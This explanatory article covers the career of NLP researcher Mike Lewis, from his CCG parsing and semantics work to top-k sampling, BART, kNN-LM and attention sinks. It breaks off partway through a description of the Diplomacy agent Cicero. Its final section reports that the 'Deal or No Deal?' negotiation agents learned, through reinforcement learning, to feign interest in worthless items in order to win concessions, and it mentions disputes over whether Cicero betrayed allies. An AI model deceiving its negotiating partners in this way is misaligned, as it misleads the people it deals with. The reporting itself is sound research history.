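# Mike Lewis (AI researcher): career and main work

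## What did Mike Lewis work on before he joined Facebook?

Mike Lewis is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse and produce human language. He has spent most of his career at Facebook, now Meta, where he worked on the language model BART, the training of Llama 3, and Cicero, a game-playing agent built around a language model. A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). His early papers belong to an older kind of NLP, whose central tool was the parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

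Mike Lewis earned a master's degree at Oxford and a PhD at Edinburgh under Mark Steedman, then did a postdoc with Luke Zettlemoyer at the University of Washington before joining Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in Seattle as a research scientist, according to his FAIR profile. The profile has no dates, but the slides for *Robust Semantics for NLP* (Steedman, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) list his thesis as *Combined Distributional and Logical Semantics*, Edinburgh, 2015.

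Lewis's doctoral thesis was about meaning, and Facebook AI Research also describes it that way. Most of his papers between 2014 and 2016 are about parsing, but parsing was only one part of his doctoral work. He included it because the theory of meaning could not run without a parser.

### Logic with learned symbols

In *Combined Distributional and Logical Semantics*, Lewis and Steedman (2013) argued that neither distributional nor formal semantics, as practised at the time, could alone equip a computer to answer a question like "Did Google buy YouTube?" from newspaper text. The text may use a different word, such as "purchased" or "acquisition", or the rest of the sentence may change the answer, as in "Google didn't take over YouTube" or "Google acquired every company". Distributional semantics takes a word's meaning from its use across a large body of text, so it copes well with "buy" and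 "purchase" but badly with "every" and "not". Formal semantics handles "every" and "not" easily because it translates sentences into logic, but it relied on hand-built dictionaries such as WordNet to identify verbs with the same meaning, and those miss a great deal.

Their method keeps formal logic but learns the predicate symbols from text. A parser first turns "Shakespeare wrote Macbeth" into a predicate with two arguments, write(Shakespeare, Macbeth). A topic model, which groups words by the contexts they share, then gives each argument a probable type, such as person, book, place or date. The types distinguish "born in Hawaii" from "born in 1961", which use the same words for different relations. Next, the system counts which pairs of names each typed predicate links across the corpus. "Write" links Shakespeare with *Macbeth* and Dickens with *Oliver Twist*. "Author of" links much the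 same pairs, so the two predicates have similar counts.

The clustering step starts with every predicate in its own cluster. It visits the predicates in random order, moves each one to the cluster whose members have the highest total similarity to it, and repeats until nothing changes. "Write" and "author" end up in the same cluster, and its arbitrary name, such as relation37, replaces both in the logical form. Lewis and Steedman didn't cluster function words but wrote their entries by hand, so that "every" becomes ∀x[p(x) → q(x)] and "not" becomes ¬p(x).

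When a word stays ambiguous, the logical form includes the probability of each possible meaning. For example, if Obama is a person with probability 0.9 and Hawaii is a place with probability 0.7, then "Obama was born in Hawaii" expresses the birthplace relation with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

For the main test, they trained the system on Gigaword, about four billion words of newswire. They made 1,000 questions from sentences in the 2010 *New York Times*, used the system to search the newspaper's 2009 articles for answers, and had human annotators mark the answers it found.

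| System | Answers returned | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relational LDA (clusters of grammatical paths, no logic) | 7,046 | 11.6% |
| Reverb (extracts relations directly from text) | 180 | 89.4% |
| Logical form alone | 203 | 95.8% |
| Logical form with WordNet | 211 | 94.8% |
| Logical form with learned clusters, top 250 answers | 250 | 94.1% |
| Logical form with learned clusters, top 500 answers | 500 | 82.0% |

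The clusters raise the number of right answers from about 194 to about 410, but also produce 90 wrong ones. WordNet adds about six right answers. Relational LDA found the most right answers (roughly 800), but it also returned more than 6,000 wrong ones and gives no confidence score to sort them by. With the clusters, the system correctly answered what Delta merged with by finding Northwest in a sentence about Delta's acquisition of Northwest. Many of the errors came from implications that hold in only one direction. Everyone elected to Congress ran for Congress, but a cluster that treats "was elected to" and "ran for" as the same relation wrongly implies that everyone who ran was elected.

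The other test used FraCaS, a hand-built collection of inference problems from the 1990s. Lewis and Steedman gave the logical forms for its 74 quantifier problems to a theorem prover. With the parser's errors in grammatical categories corrected by hand, the system solved 89% of the problems with one premise and 80% of those with several. MacCartney and Manning had earlier reached 98% on single-premise problems, but their method could not attempt the others. Lewis and Steedman's results are development figures. There was no held-out set because each problem tests a different point, and they built the dictionary entries for quantifiers on the same problems they reported.

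The experiments also barely test the combination itself. FraCaS requires no knowledge of synonyms, so the clusters have no effect there. The question-answering experiment did not use the theorem prover, which would have been slow on a large corpus, and only checked whether the predicates and arguments matched. The paper showed that one representation can serve both purposes, but not that it performs well on sentences that need both at once.

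Lewis then worked on the one-way implications. Steedman and colleagues recount that he used entailment graphs, which record that conquering a country implies invading it and that invading implies attacking it, but not the reverse. "Attack" then carries one relation symbol, "invade" two and "conquer" three, so it follows by ordinary logic that anyone who didn't attack a country didn't conquer it. A companion project applied the clusters across languages. A translation program gave its 50 best English candidates for a French sentence, and where the top one differed in meaning from the original, the project picked the one closest in meaning. Bilingual annotators preferred the new choice in 39% of cases and the old one in 5%, and had no preference in the other 56%. In 2017, Steedman still described mining such meanings from text as only a proof of concept.

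### The A* parser

All of this depended on the parser. Without the hand corrections, accuracy on FraCaS fell from 89% to 70% with single premises and from 80% to 50% with multiple ones. Parsing was also slow. *A∗ CCG Parsing with a Supertag-factored Model* (Lewis and Steedman, 2014) says that the C&C parser, the standard at the time, would have needed more than 40 days of processor time to parse Gigaword on the Edinburgh machines. The paper describes a replacement called EasyCCG.

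CCG stands for Combinatory Categorial Grammar, a theory that Steedman had developed over many years. Each word has a detailed category, and a few general rules combine the categories into a sentence. Stephen Clark, one of C&C's two creators, gives a short introduction in *Something Old, Something New* (2021). Categories are built from a few atoms, such as S for sentence and NP for noun phrase, and slashes that show which side a missing piece belongs on. "Sleeps" has the category S\NP, which means that it forms a sentence with a noun phrase on its left. "Eats", when it has an object, is (S\NP)/NP, which takes a noun phrase on the right first and then one on the left.

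The category assigned to a word is called its supertag, and it largely determines how the word can combine with others. In "I saw squirrels with nuts", the supertag of "with" determines whether "with nuts" describes the squirrels or the seeing. EasyCCG used 425 supertags and only 10 rule types for joining two phrases.

If the supertags settle nearly everything, perhaps a parser needs to score nothing else. That is the bet Lewis and Steedman made. A classifier looks at each word with three neighbours on either side and gives a probability to every supertag. The score of a whole tree is the product of the probabilities of its supertags:

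$$p_1(c_1) \times p_2(c_2) \times \cdots \times p_n(c_n)$$

where $p_k(c)$ is the probability of supertag $c$ for word $k$. The tree itself gets no score. It only has to exist, meaning that the rules can join those supertags into a complete sentence.

Finding the best such tree is a job for A* search, a method that explores the most promising partial solutions first. It guarantees the best result if its estimate of the remaining score is never too pessimistic. Here the priority of a partial tree covering words $i$ to $j$ is

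$$\prod_{k=i}^{j} p_k(c_k) \;\times \prod_{k<i \text{ or } k>j} \max_{c}\, p_k(c)$$

The left-hand factor is the partial tree's score so far. The right-hand factor is the score from giving every word outside that tree its most probable supertag, even if those supertags don't fit together. No complete tree that includes the partial tree can score higher than the product of the two, so the estimate is never too low.

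The example sentence is "Ann eats fish". The probabilities are invented, and the example uses only the two simplest rules, which attach a missing phrase on the right or on the left.

| Word | Most probable supertag | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | NP, 0.9 | N/N, 0.1 |
| eats | S\NP, 0.6 | (S\NP)/NP, 0.4 |
| fish | NP, 0.8 | S\NP, 0.2 |

1. The three most probable supertags all start with priority 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432, so the search takes them first. "Ann" and "eats" join into a sentence, S, whose priority is still 0.432. But this S leaves "fish" over, and no rule attaches a spare NP to a finished sentence.
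2. The next item in the queue is the transitive "eats", with priority 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. It joins with "fish" to give S\NP over two words, again at 0.288.
3. That phrase joins with "Ann" to give an S over all three words. Its score is 0.288, and there is nothing outside it left to estimate.
4. The items still waiting are "fish" as a verb, at 0.108, and "Ann" as N/N, at 0.048. Both figures are upper limits on any tree that uses those supertags, so the search can stop. The tree it has is the best one.

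The search never built anything from the two unlikely supertags. This is very common in practice, because the classifier's first choice is right for more than 90% of words and so the estimate is often exact. C&C could not work like this because it filled in a full chart of possible phrases. To keep the chart manageable, it first cut the supertags to an average of 1.27 per word. Even its loosest setting threw away the correct parse for a fifth of sentences.

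EasyCCG, with some mild pruning that mostly sped up the classifier, parsed 186 sentences a second, while C&C parsed 45 on the same machine, even though C&C was heavily optimised C++ and EasyCCG was a simple Java program. The usual measure of accuracy is F1, which combines the share of the parser's word-to-word links that are right with the share of the right links that it finds. EasyCCG scored lower than C&C on newswire, the kind of text both parsers had trained on (83.4 to 85.3), but higher on Wikipedia (81.8 to 80.6) and biomedical abstracts (77.2 to 74.9).

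The classifier contributed a lot to those out-of-domain wins. When Lewis and Steedman put their supertags into C&C, the combination beat EasyCCG on all three kinds of text, though by only about 0.7 points on text other than newswire. So C&C's elaborate model of grammatical links helped, but mostly on text like its training data. The guarantee also means that the search takes exponential time in the worst case. One 249-word sentence in the development data took 37 seconds, three times as long as the other 1,912 sentences put together.

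### Washington: a better tagger, then a score for the tree

Every mistake EasyCCG makes occurs either because the supertags are wrong or because correct supertags still allow more than one tree. Lewis addressed these two problems in turn in his postdoc papers with Zettlemoyer.

A window of three words on each side is sometimes too narrow. In "The doctor sent for the patient arrived", the supertag of "sent" depends on the last word. In *LSTM CCG Parsing* (2016), Lewis, Lee and Zettlemoyer replaced the window with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that read a sentence word by word and retain information from the words already read. One stack of LSTMs reads left to right and another right to left, and the parser combines their outputs into probabilities for each word's supertags. Accuracy on development data was 94.1% with both directions, compared with 89.5% for the backward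 stack alone, 83.5% for the forward stack alone and 91.3% for the old window-based network.

Training on unannotated text brought this to 94.9%. The method, tri-training, runs two different parsers over the text and keeps only the sentences on which they agree, which added 43 million words of training data. The search was unchanged from 2014.

The new tagger raised the parser's F1 on the newswire test set from 83.3 to 88.1, higher than that of any earlier CCG parser available for comparison. On biomedical text, F1 was 82.2, up from the previous best of 77.7. The tagger needs no information from the half-built tree, so it could process thousands of sentences at once on a graphics processor, and the whole parser ran at 2,670 sentences a second.

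More surprisingly, adding an explicit model of links between words to the tri-trained system lowered its score slightly, from 88.1 to 87.8. The parser did need a strict grammar, however. When Lewis and colleagues treated nearly all the basic categories as interchangeable, F1 on development sentences dropped from 87.9 to 78.3. Tagging errors remained the main limit on accuracy. F1 was 97.7 on the roughly half of sentences where every supertag was right, and 80.3 on the rest.

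Some ambiguity remained that supertags cannot resolve. In "houses in suburbs of Paris", the same supertags allow "of Paris" to attach to the suburbs or to the houses. The 2016 parser always attached to the nearer phrase. EasyCCG had attached to the farther one because that did better on the 2014 development data, but doing so in the 2016 parser lowered the score by 5.2 points. A perfect choice in every such case would have scored 1.3 points higher than the nearer-phrase rule.

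The obvious remedy is to score the tree as well. Lee, Lewis and Zettlemoyer did so in *Global Neural CCG Parsing with Optimality Guarantees* (2016) with a recursive neural network, which computes a representation of each partial tree from the representations of its parts. Normally, if two partial trees cover the same words and have the same category, a parser can keep only the better one, since nothing later will distinguish them. But when the score depends on everything inside the tree, the lower-scoring one may still be part of the best complete tree. The parser therefore has to search among all possible partial trees, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the sentence.

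They solved this by adding the global model's score to the supertag model's. The supertag model gives a tight estimate of how much the rest of the sentence can add to the score. The global model has only a loose bound, but it needs to cover just the effects that supertags miss. They trained the global model with an objective meant to keep the search efficient as well as accurate.

F1 rose from 87.5 to 88.4 on development data and from 88.1 to 88.7 on the test set. The search found the provably highest-scoring parse under the model for 99.8% of development sentences and 99.9% of test sentences. This guarantee rules out search errors but not the model's own errors. Parsing was also slower, because the recursive network has to run each time the search reaches a new partial tree.

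Facebook AI Research credits Lewis with a Best Paper award at EMNLP 2016, one of the main NLP conferences. His author page in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive, lists two papers from that conference: the global parser, and *Human-in-the-Loop Parsing*, written with Luheng He, Julian Michael and Zettlemoyer. Neither page identifies the winning paper, but it was very probably the global parser.

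Systems that use pre-trained language models have since outperformed both 2016 parsers. Clark reports 96.2% supertagging accuracy for a 2020 system that further trains a pre-trained language model on supertagging data. He used related models to raise the parsing score to almost 93.

### Leaving the parser out

In 2017 Lewis co-wrote *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* with Kenton Lee, Luheng He and Zettlemoyer. Coreference resolution means deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, for instance whether "she" is the doctor or the patient. The new model did without the parser or hand-written rules that systems normally used to pick out candidate expressions. It treated every stretch of words in a document as a candidate, learned which earlier stretch each one referred back to, and discarded unlikely candidates early to keep the number manageable. It beat the previous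 best result on the standard OntoNotes benchmark by 1.5 F1, and by 3.1 with five models combined.

This result was awkward for someone who had spent several years making parsers faster and more exact, but it did not settle the question. In another 2017 paper, on working out who did what to whom in a sentence, the same four authors found that better syntactic parsers could still improve their neural model.

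Lewis had moved to Facebook by the time the coreference paper appeared at EMNLP 2017. *LSTM CCG Parsing*, from June 2016, lists him at the University of Washington, but Lee and colleagues' slides for their EMNLP talk that November mark him as "Now at Facebook AI Research". His paper on negotiating agents, "Deal or No Deal?", was also presented there in 2017.

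## Which language-model papers is he best known for, and who wrote them with him?

On his X profile, Lewis lists Cicero, BART, RoBERTa, attention sinks, kNN-LM, top-k sampling and "Deal or No Deal?". Cicero and "Deal or No Deal?" are about agents that negotiate in words. The other five are about how to train language models, generate text from them, and help them remember more or run for longer. Lewis is first author on only one of those five, BART.

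### Top-k sampling

In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) tried to make a language model write stories and had trouble choosing each next token from the probabilities the model assigned. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, produced short, generic sentences and stock phrases. Drawing at random from the entire vocabulary sometimes produced a very unlikely word, and the model then had to continue from a kind of mistake it had never seen in training.

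Their solution takes up one paragraph. Keep only the k most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draw one. Here is the method with k = 3 and invented probabilities for the word after "The warrior drew her":

| Next token | Model's probability | After top-k |
|---|---|---|
| sword | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| blade | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| breath | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| curtains | 0.12 | 0 |
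| parsnip | 0.08 | 0 |

The top three probabilities add up to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives the right-hand column. The two bad options have a combined probability of only 0.20, but a story has many words. If the risk were the same at every step, unrestricted sampling would pick at least one bad word in a run of ten about 89% of the time.

Fan and colleagues used top-k with k = 10. Most of their paper describes a system that first writes a premise and then a story to fit it. They trained it on 272,600 stories from a Reddit forum, and human judges preferred its stories to those of a model without the premise step 67% of the time. The same three authors also used top-k with k = 10 in *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (2019).

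Top-k sampling's weakness is that k is fixed. After "Once upon a", one token is nearly certain and the rest of the top ten are mostly poor choices, while after "Her name was" there are hundreds of good options. Top-p sampling, a later method from other researchers, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, so the number of tokens varies with the context.

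*Min-k Sampling* (2026) still lists top-k among the widely used methods and compares a new one against it. But top-k may not do much at ordinary settings, at least on questions with one right answer. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested top-k and similar methods on ten open-weight models, using school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Raising a model's temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more probable, and most systems set it between 0.6 and 1.0 by default. At 0.7 and 1.0, none of the methods beat plain sampling on the six models whose accuracy held up as the temperature rose. At 1.3, the other four models often rambled without reaching an answer, and every method helped them. This fits the reasoning from 2018, since cutting off unlikely tokens only matters if the model would otherwise draw them. It doesn't show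 whether top-k still improves stories.

Lewis returned to the problem as the last of eight authors on *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). The method favours tokens that are much more probable under a large model than under a small one, as long as the large model gives them at least a tenth of the probability of its top token. Human judges preferred the results to top-p text for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse. In 2024 Lewis co-wrote a paper on a variant that contrasts one model's predictions with and without a source document, to keep its output faithful to the document.

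### RoBERTa and BART

Both of these 2019 models build on BERT, a Google model that learns by predicting tokens hidden from it. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that BERT had been significantly undertrained. With more data, bigger batches and a few other changes to the training method, the same design could match or beat every model released since BERT. Lewis was eighth of the paper's ten authors. RoBERTa now belongs to an earlier generation, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, class it with BERT as one of the "classical language models".

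BERT is poor at writing because it predicts each missing token separately. GPT models write well, but each prediction can only use the text to its left. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) combined the two designs. BART has an encoder, which reads a damaged text in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the original text from left to right. Both parts are Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

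Since the decoder writes the whole text from scratch, the damaged version can have a different length from the original. One kind of damage, text infilling, replaces a run of words with a single blank, so "The ship left port at dawn. Nobody waved." becomes "The ship ___ dawn. Nobody waved." The blank doesn't show how many words are missing, and sometimes none are. Another kind shuffles the sentences. After both, the encoder gets "Nobody waved. The ship ___ dawn." and the decoder has to produce the original.

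Lewis and his co-authors tried several kinds of text damage with small models of similar size, then fine-tuned each one for particular tasks. The table gives F1 for SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. The other columns give perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in a model's prediction of each next token. A perplexity of 6 is like choosing among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better. XSum and CNN/DM are collections of news summaries, and ELI5 has long answers to open questions.

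| Pre-training | SQuAD (F1) | XSum | CNN/DM | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide single tokens | 90.4 | 7.08 | 6.10 | 25.05 |
| Delete tokens | 90.4 | 6.90 | 5.87 | 24.61 |
| Text infilling | 90.8 | 6.61 | 5.83 | 24.26 |
| Start the document at a random token | 77.2 | 17.14 | 10.59 | 53.69 |
| Shuffle sentences | 85.4 | 10.93 | 7.89 | 41.87 |
| Infilling and shuffling | 90.8 | 6.62 | 5.41 | 24.17 |
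| No damage, plain left-to-right prediction | 76.7 | 7.00 | 6.56 | 21.40 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from infilling. Shuffling works poorly on its own, and adding it to infilling clearly helps only on CNN/DM. The full-size BART used both anyway, because the team guessed that a larger model would learn more from shuffling. They trained it on the same 160 gigabytes of text as RoBERTa, with 30% of the tokens hidden.

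The large model roughly matched RoBERTa at classification and question answering, so training it to generate text had done little harm to its performance on those tasks. Its big gains were in summarisation, which is usually measured with ROUGE, a score based on the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. On XSum, whose summaries rarely copy the article, ROUGE-1 (the version for single words) rose from 38.8 for the best earlier system in the comparison to 45.1. On CNN/DM, where copying the first three sentences already does well, it rose only from 43.3 to 44.2. The 2019 preprint gives the largest gain as 6 points, but the abstract of the published 2020 version, on his author page in the ACL Anthology, gives it as 3.5.

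BART's summaries also contained made-up details. One attributed a study of coral reefs to the journal *Science*, an attribution that was not in the source article. In 2020 Lewis co-wrote a paper with Alex Wang and Kyunghyun Cho on a method for catching such errors. The method answers the same questions from the summary and from the source, then checks for answers that differ.

A multilingual version, mBART, followed in 2020 and improved translation for languages with little training data by up to 12 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The large language models that came next, including Llama 3, mostly dropped BART's separate encoder and just predict text from left to right. The ELI5 column looks like an early hint of this, because plain left-to-right prediction scored best there, on the task most like answering a chatbot user's open question.

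### kNN-LM and retrieval

Lewis is the last of five authors on *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), work that Urvashi Khandelwal did as an intern at Facebook. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues suspected that language models are better at recognising that two contexts are alike than at predicting what follows. Similarly, a reader can see that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should lead to much the same next words without knowing any of Dickens's titles.

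Their method, kNN-LM, adds a memory to a model that has already finished training:

1. Run the model once over a collection of text. At each position, store the vector that the model computes for the context, together with the token that actually came next.
2. To make a prediction, compute the vector for the new context and find the stored vectors closest to it. The experiments used 1,024 of these neighbours.
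3. Let each neighbour vote for the token stored with it, with closer neighbours counting for more.
4. Mix the result with the model's own prediction.

In symbols, for a context $x$ with vector $f(x)$ and a possible next token $y$:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i,\, f(x))}$$

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

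The sum is over the retrieved neighbours, each with a stored vector $k_i$ and a next token $v_i$, and $d$ is the distance between vectors. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.25 in the main experiment. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.10 and the neighbours give it 0.80, its probability in the mixture is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.275.

On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the memory lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it held only text the model had already trained on. Adding a second memory, for the document in progress, brought perplexity down to 15.79, a record at the time. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens, with a memory of 3 billion, reached 13.73, which was better than the 15.17 reached by a model trained on all 3 billion.

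Later work has cast more doubt on the explanation for kNN-LM's gains than on the gains themselves. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval by combining two of the model's internal representations. Khandelwal and colleagues had also concluded that the memory helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts, but they based this on reading examples where the memory had done much better than the model, which could not show them where it did worse. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) found that kNN-LM makes predictions of rare tokens worse. The test used GPT-2 on text from outside its training data, which is where the method normally does best.

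In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024), Geng, Zhao and Rush found that kNN-LMs also struggle to combine several facts into a new one, even with perfect retrieval, although they do well on tasks that mostly need memory.

Retrieval caught on in a simpler form, which adds the retrieved text to the model's input. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) did this with passages from Wikipedia, using BART to write the answers. The first author is Patrick Lewis, a different person, and Mike Lewis is eighth of twelve authors. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats the approach as established, and *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites several newer variants. Mike Lewis's later system REPLUG (2024) also just adds retrieved documents to the input.

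### Attention sinks

To process a token, a Transformer gives a score to each earlier token, and the scores decide how much information it takes from each. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. A model that is writing text keeps a stored record of every earlier token for this purpose, so a long conversation uses more and more memory. An obvious economy is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this ruins the output as soon as the very first tokens drop out. Guangxuan Xiao, then at MIT, did part of the work as an intern at Meta, and Lewis is again last of five authors.

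This happens because the attention weights must add up to 1. Often no earlier token is especially relevant, but the weight still has to go somewhere. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, so during training the model learns to put the spare weight there. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks.

If the first token contributes 90 to the denominator and all the others together contribute 10, the others share a tenth of the weight. Removing the first token leaves them with all of it, so each counts ten times as much as before. Training never included this situation.

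Xiao and colleagues tested this on a 65,000-token book with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, it was still only 5.60, so these tokens matter because of their position and hardly at all because of their content.

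Their method, StreamingLLM, therefore keeps the first four tokens permanently and uses the rest of the memory for the most recent ones. It also numbers tokens by their place in the memory, not in the full text, so positions never exceed those used in training. Four families of models ran stably over 4 million tokens this way, without further training. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast as the only alternative of similar quality, which rebuilds the memory for every new token.

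One of the four families, MPT, uses ALiBi, a way of representing word order that Lewis had earlier developed with Ofir Press and Noah Smith to help models handle texts longer than those they were trained on. Xiao and colleagues found that ALiBi alone failed on texts far longer than the training texts.

A chatbot could use StreamingLLM to talk for days, but the method does not lengthen the model's memory, because the model loses anything outside its window. In the team's own recall test, the answer to each question was just 20 lines back.

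They also suggested training models with a dedicated sink from the start. In a small model trained with one extra token at the beginning of every text, that token alone was enough to keep the output stable. OpenAI later did something related in its gpt-oss models. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), each attention head in these models (one of the many units that compute such weights in parallel) has a learnable outlet for spare weight, though the first token still attracts a lot of attention in some layers. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Xiao and colleagues and an essay by Evan Miller, who had proposed changing softmax so that the weights need not add up to 1.

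Of the methods here, this one has the most active research today. Su and colleagues cover more than 200 studies of attention sinks. Researchers have shifted their emphasis from using sinks to removing them, because the extreme values that come with them can destabilise training and make models harder to run at low numerical precision. It is unclear how far sinks can be removed. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that a model with ordinary softmax needs them for some tasks.

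### The co-authors

The ACL Anthology counts how many papers Lewis has written with each co-author. These are the highest totals:

| Co-author | Joint papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Zettlemoyer | 25 | Nearly everything since the postdoc |
| Sewon Min | 7 | Learning from examples in the prompt, factual accuracy |
| Wen-tau Yih | 6 | Retrieval, factual accuracy |
| Mark Steedman | 5 | Meaning and parsing |
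| Luheng He | 5 | Parsing and sentence structure |
| Hannaneh Hajishirzi | 5 | The same as Min, who co-wrote all five |

Lewis's best-known paper with Min is probably *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). People often show a language model a few solved examples before giving it a new case. Min, Lewis and their co-authors replaced the answers in those examples with random ones, and across 12 models this barely lowered performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible answers.

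The counts are too low because the Anthology leaves out much of what Lewis published elsewhere, including the papers on RoBERTa, kNN-LM, retrieval-augmented generation, attention sinks, Cicero and Llama 3. Zettlemoyer co-wrote the RoBERTa and kNN-LM papers, which brings his total to at least 27, and Yih co-wrote the retrieval-augmented generation paper, which brings his to at least 7.

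## How did his negotiation and Diplomacy agents work, and did they deceive?

The other two items on Lewis's X list, "Deal or No Deal?" and Cicero, are agents that bargain with people in ordinary English. In 2017 Lewis and his co-authors reported that their bargaining agents had learned to deceive. In 2022 he said that Cicero would never intentionally betray an ally, but critics who read the game logs disagreed.

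### "Deal or No Deal?"

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole pool. The agents exchanged messages until one declared a deal, and then each separately recorded who got what. Both scored 0 if the records differed or if they gave up, which the rules allowed after ten turns.

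The team paid online workers to play this game with each other and collected 5,808 dialogues. They then built the agent in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** A neural network reads one player's values and learns to predict every word of the human dialogues, followed by the final division. It predicts the partner's words as well as its own, so it can simulate a whole negotiation by itself.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The network bargains with a fixed copy of itself. Training makes the words it used more probable after a better score than usual, and less probable after a worse one.
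3. **Rollouts.** A rollout is a simulated continuation of the dialogue. Before each turn the agent drafts ten messages, simulates five continuations of each to the end, and sends the message with the best average score.

This example rollout uses invented numbers and only three drafts. The book is worth 6 to the agent, the hat 4 and the three balls nothing. The partner has just asked for the book and the balls.

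| Draft message | Agent's score in five simulations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Deal." | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| "I need the book, you can have the rest." | 6, 6, 6, 0, 6 | 4.8 |
| "I want the book and the balls." | 10, 10, 6, 0, 10 | 7.2 |

The agent sends the third message, although the balls are worthless to it. In three of the five simulations it gives them up in return for the hat and ends with everything it values. (The real system also multiplies each score by the probability of the recorded deal, to allow for mismatched records.)

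The team tested four versions against the imitation agent and against people, who believed they were talking to other people. In each pair of scores, the agent's average comes first, and a failed negotiation counts as 0.

| Version | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
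| With rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The full system outscored its human partners, but it scored slightly lower against them than plain imitation did, because 43% of its negotiations failed. It often reworded the same demand, which worked on the simulated partner, but people preferred to walk away with nothing. Rollouts alone scored highest against people.

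Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of an agent feigning interest in a worthless item and later conceding it, though they don't give a count. In their example, two hats were worth 5 each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The agent offered the human the ball and asked for everything else. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats and got them, which gave it the maximum score of 10.

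Nobody had programmed this. The workers had generally been honest, so imitation alone made such bluffs unlikely, but the search for a high score could still find them. "Deceive" may be a strong word here, since the agent never said that it valued the books and people often open a negotiation by asking for too much. The tactic also doesn't require a model of what the partner believes, only that asking for too much tends to lead to a high score, as in the invented rollout.

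### The "invented language"

Later in 2017, news stories claimed that Facebook had shut down its bots because they had invented their own language. The paper, which came out before those stories, describes an ordinary training problem. When both agents learned at the same time, their messages drifted away from human language. The score depended only on how they divided the items, not on whether their English was readable.

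The team wanted an agent that could bargain with people, so they kept one of the two agents fixed and made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. The experiments continued with this setup, which produced all the results above. The paper cites two other 2017 projects in which agents developed languages through reinforcement learning, so the drift wasn't a new discovery. Lewis returned to the problem with Athul Paul Jacob and Jacob Andreas in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021).

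### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. Players rarely get far without support from others, but their promises aren't binding.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) presented Cicero, the first AI agent to reach human level in the full game with conversation. Lewis was one of the paper's four corresponding authors and one of 14, out of 26, listed as equal contributors. He worked on the algorithms, code and experiments and helped write the paper. He also presents Cicero's dialogue abilities on Meta's website for the project.

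Cicero has a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages to fit them. The planner starts from a model of how people usually move after a given conversation, then adjusts for what would benefit each player. Roughly, the predicted probability of a move $a$ is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human would play the move, $Q(a)$ is the share of the final score it should bring, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit.

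Suppose England has promised to leave the Channel. The human model predicts an 80% chance that it will leave and a 20% chance that it will attack, and an attack would gain England an extra 0.03 of the final score. The predicted chance of an attack is then about 22% with $\lambda$ at 0.3 and about 83% with $\lambda$ at 0.01. Cicero mixes predictions over a range of $\lambda$ values, so it gives a promise some weight without fully trusting it.

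A message then comes about as follows:

1. The planner picks Cicero's own best move for the turn.
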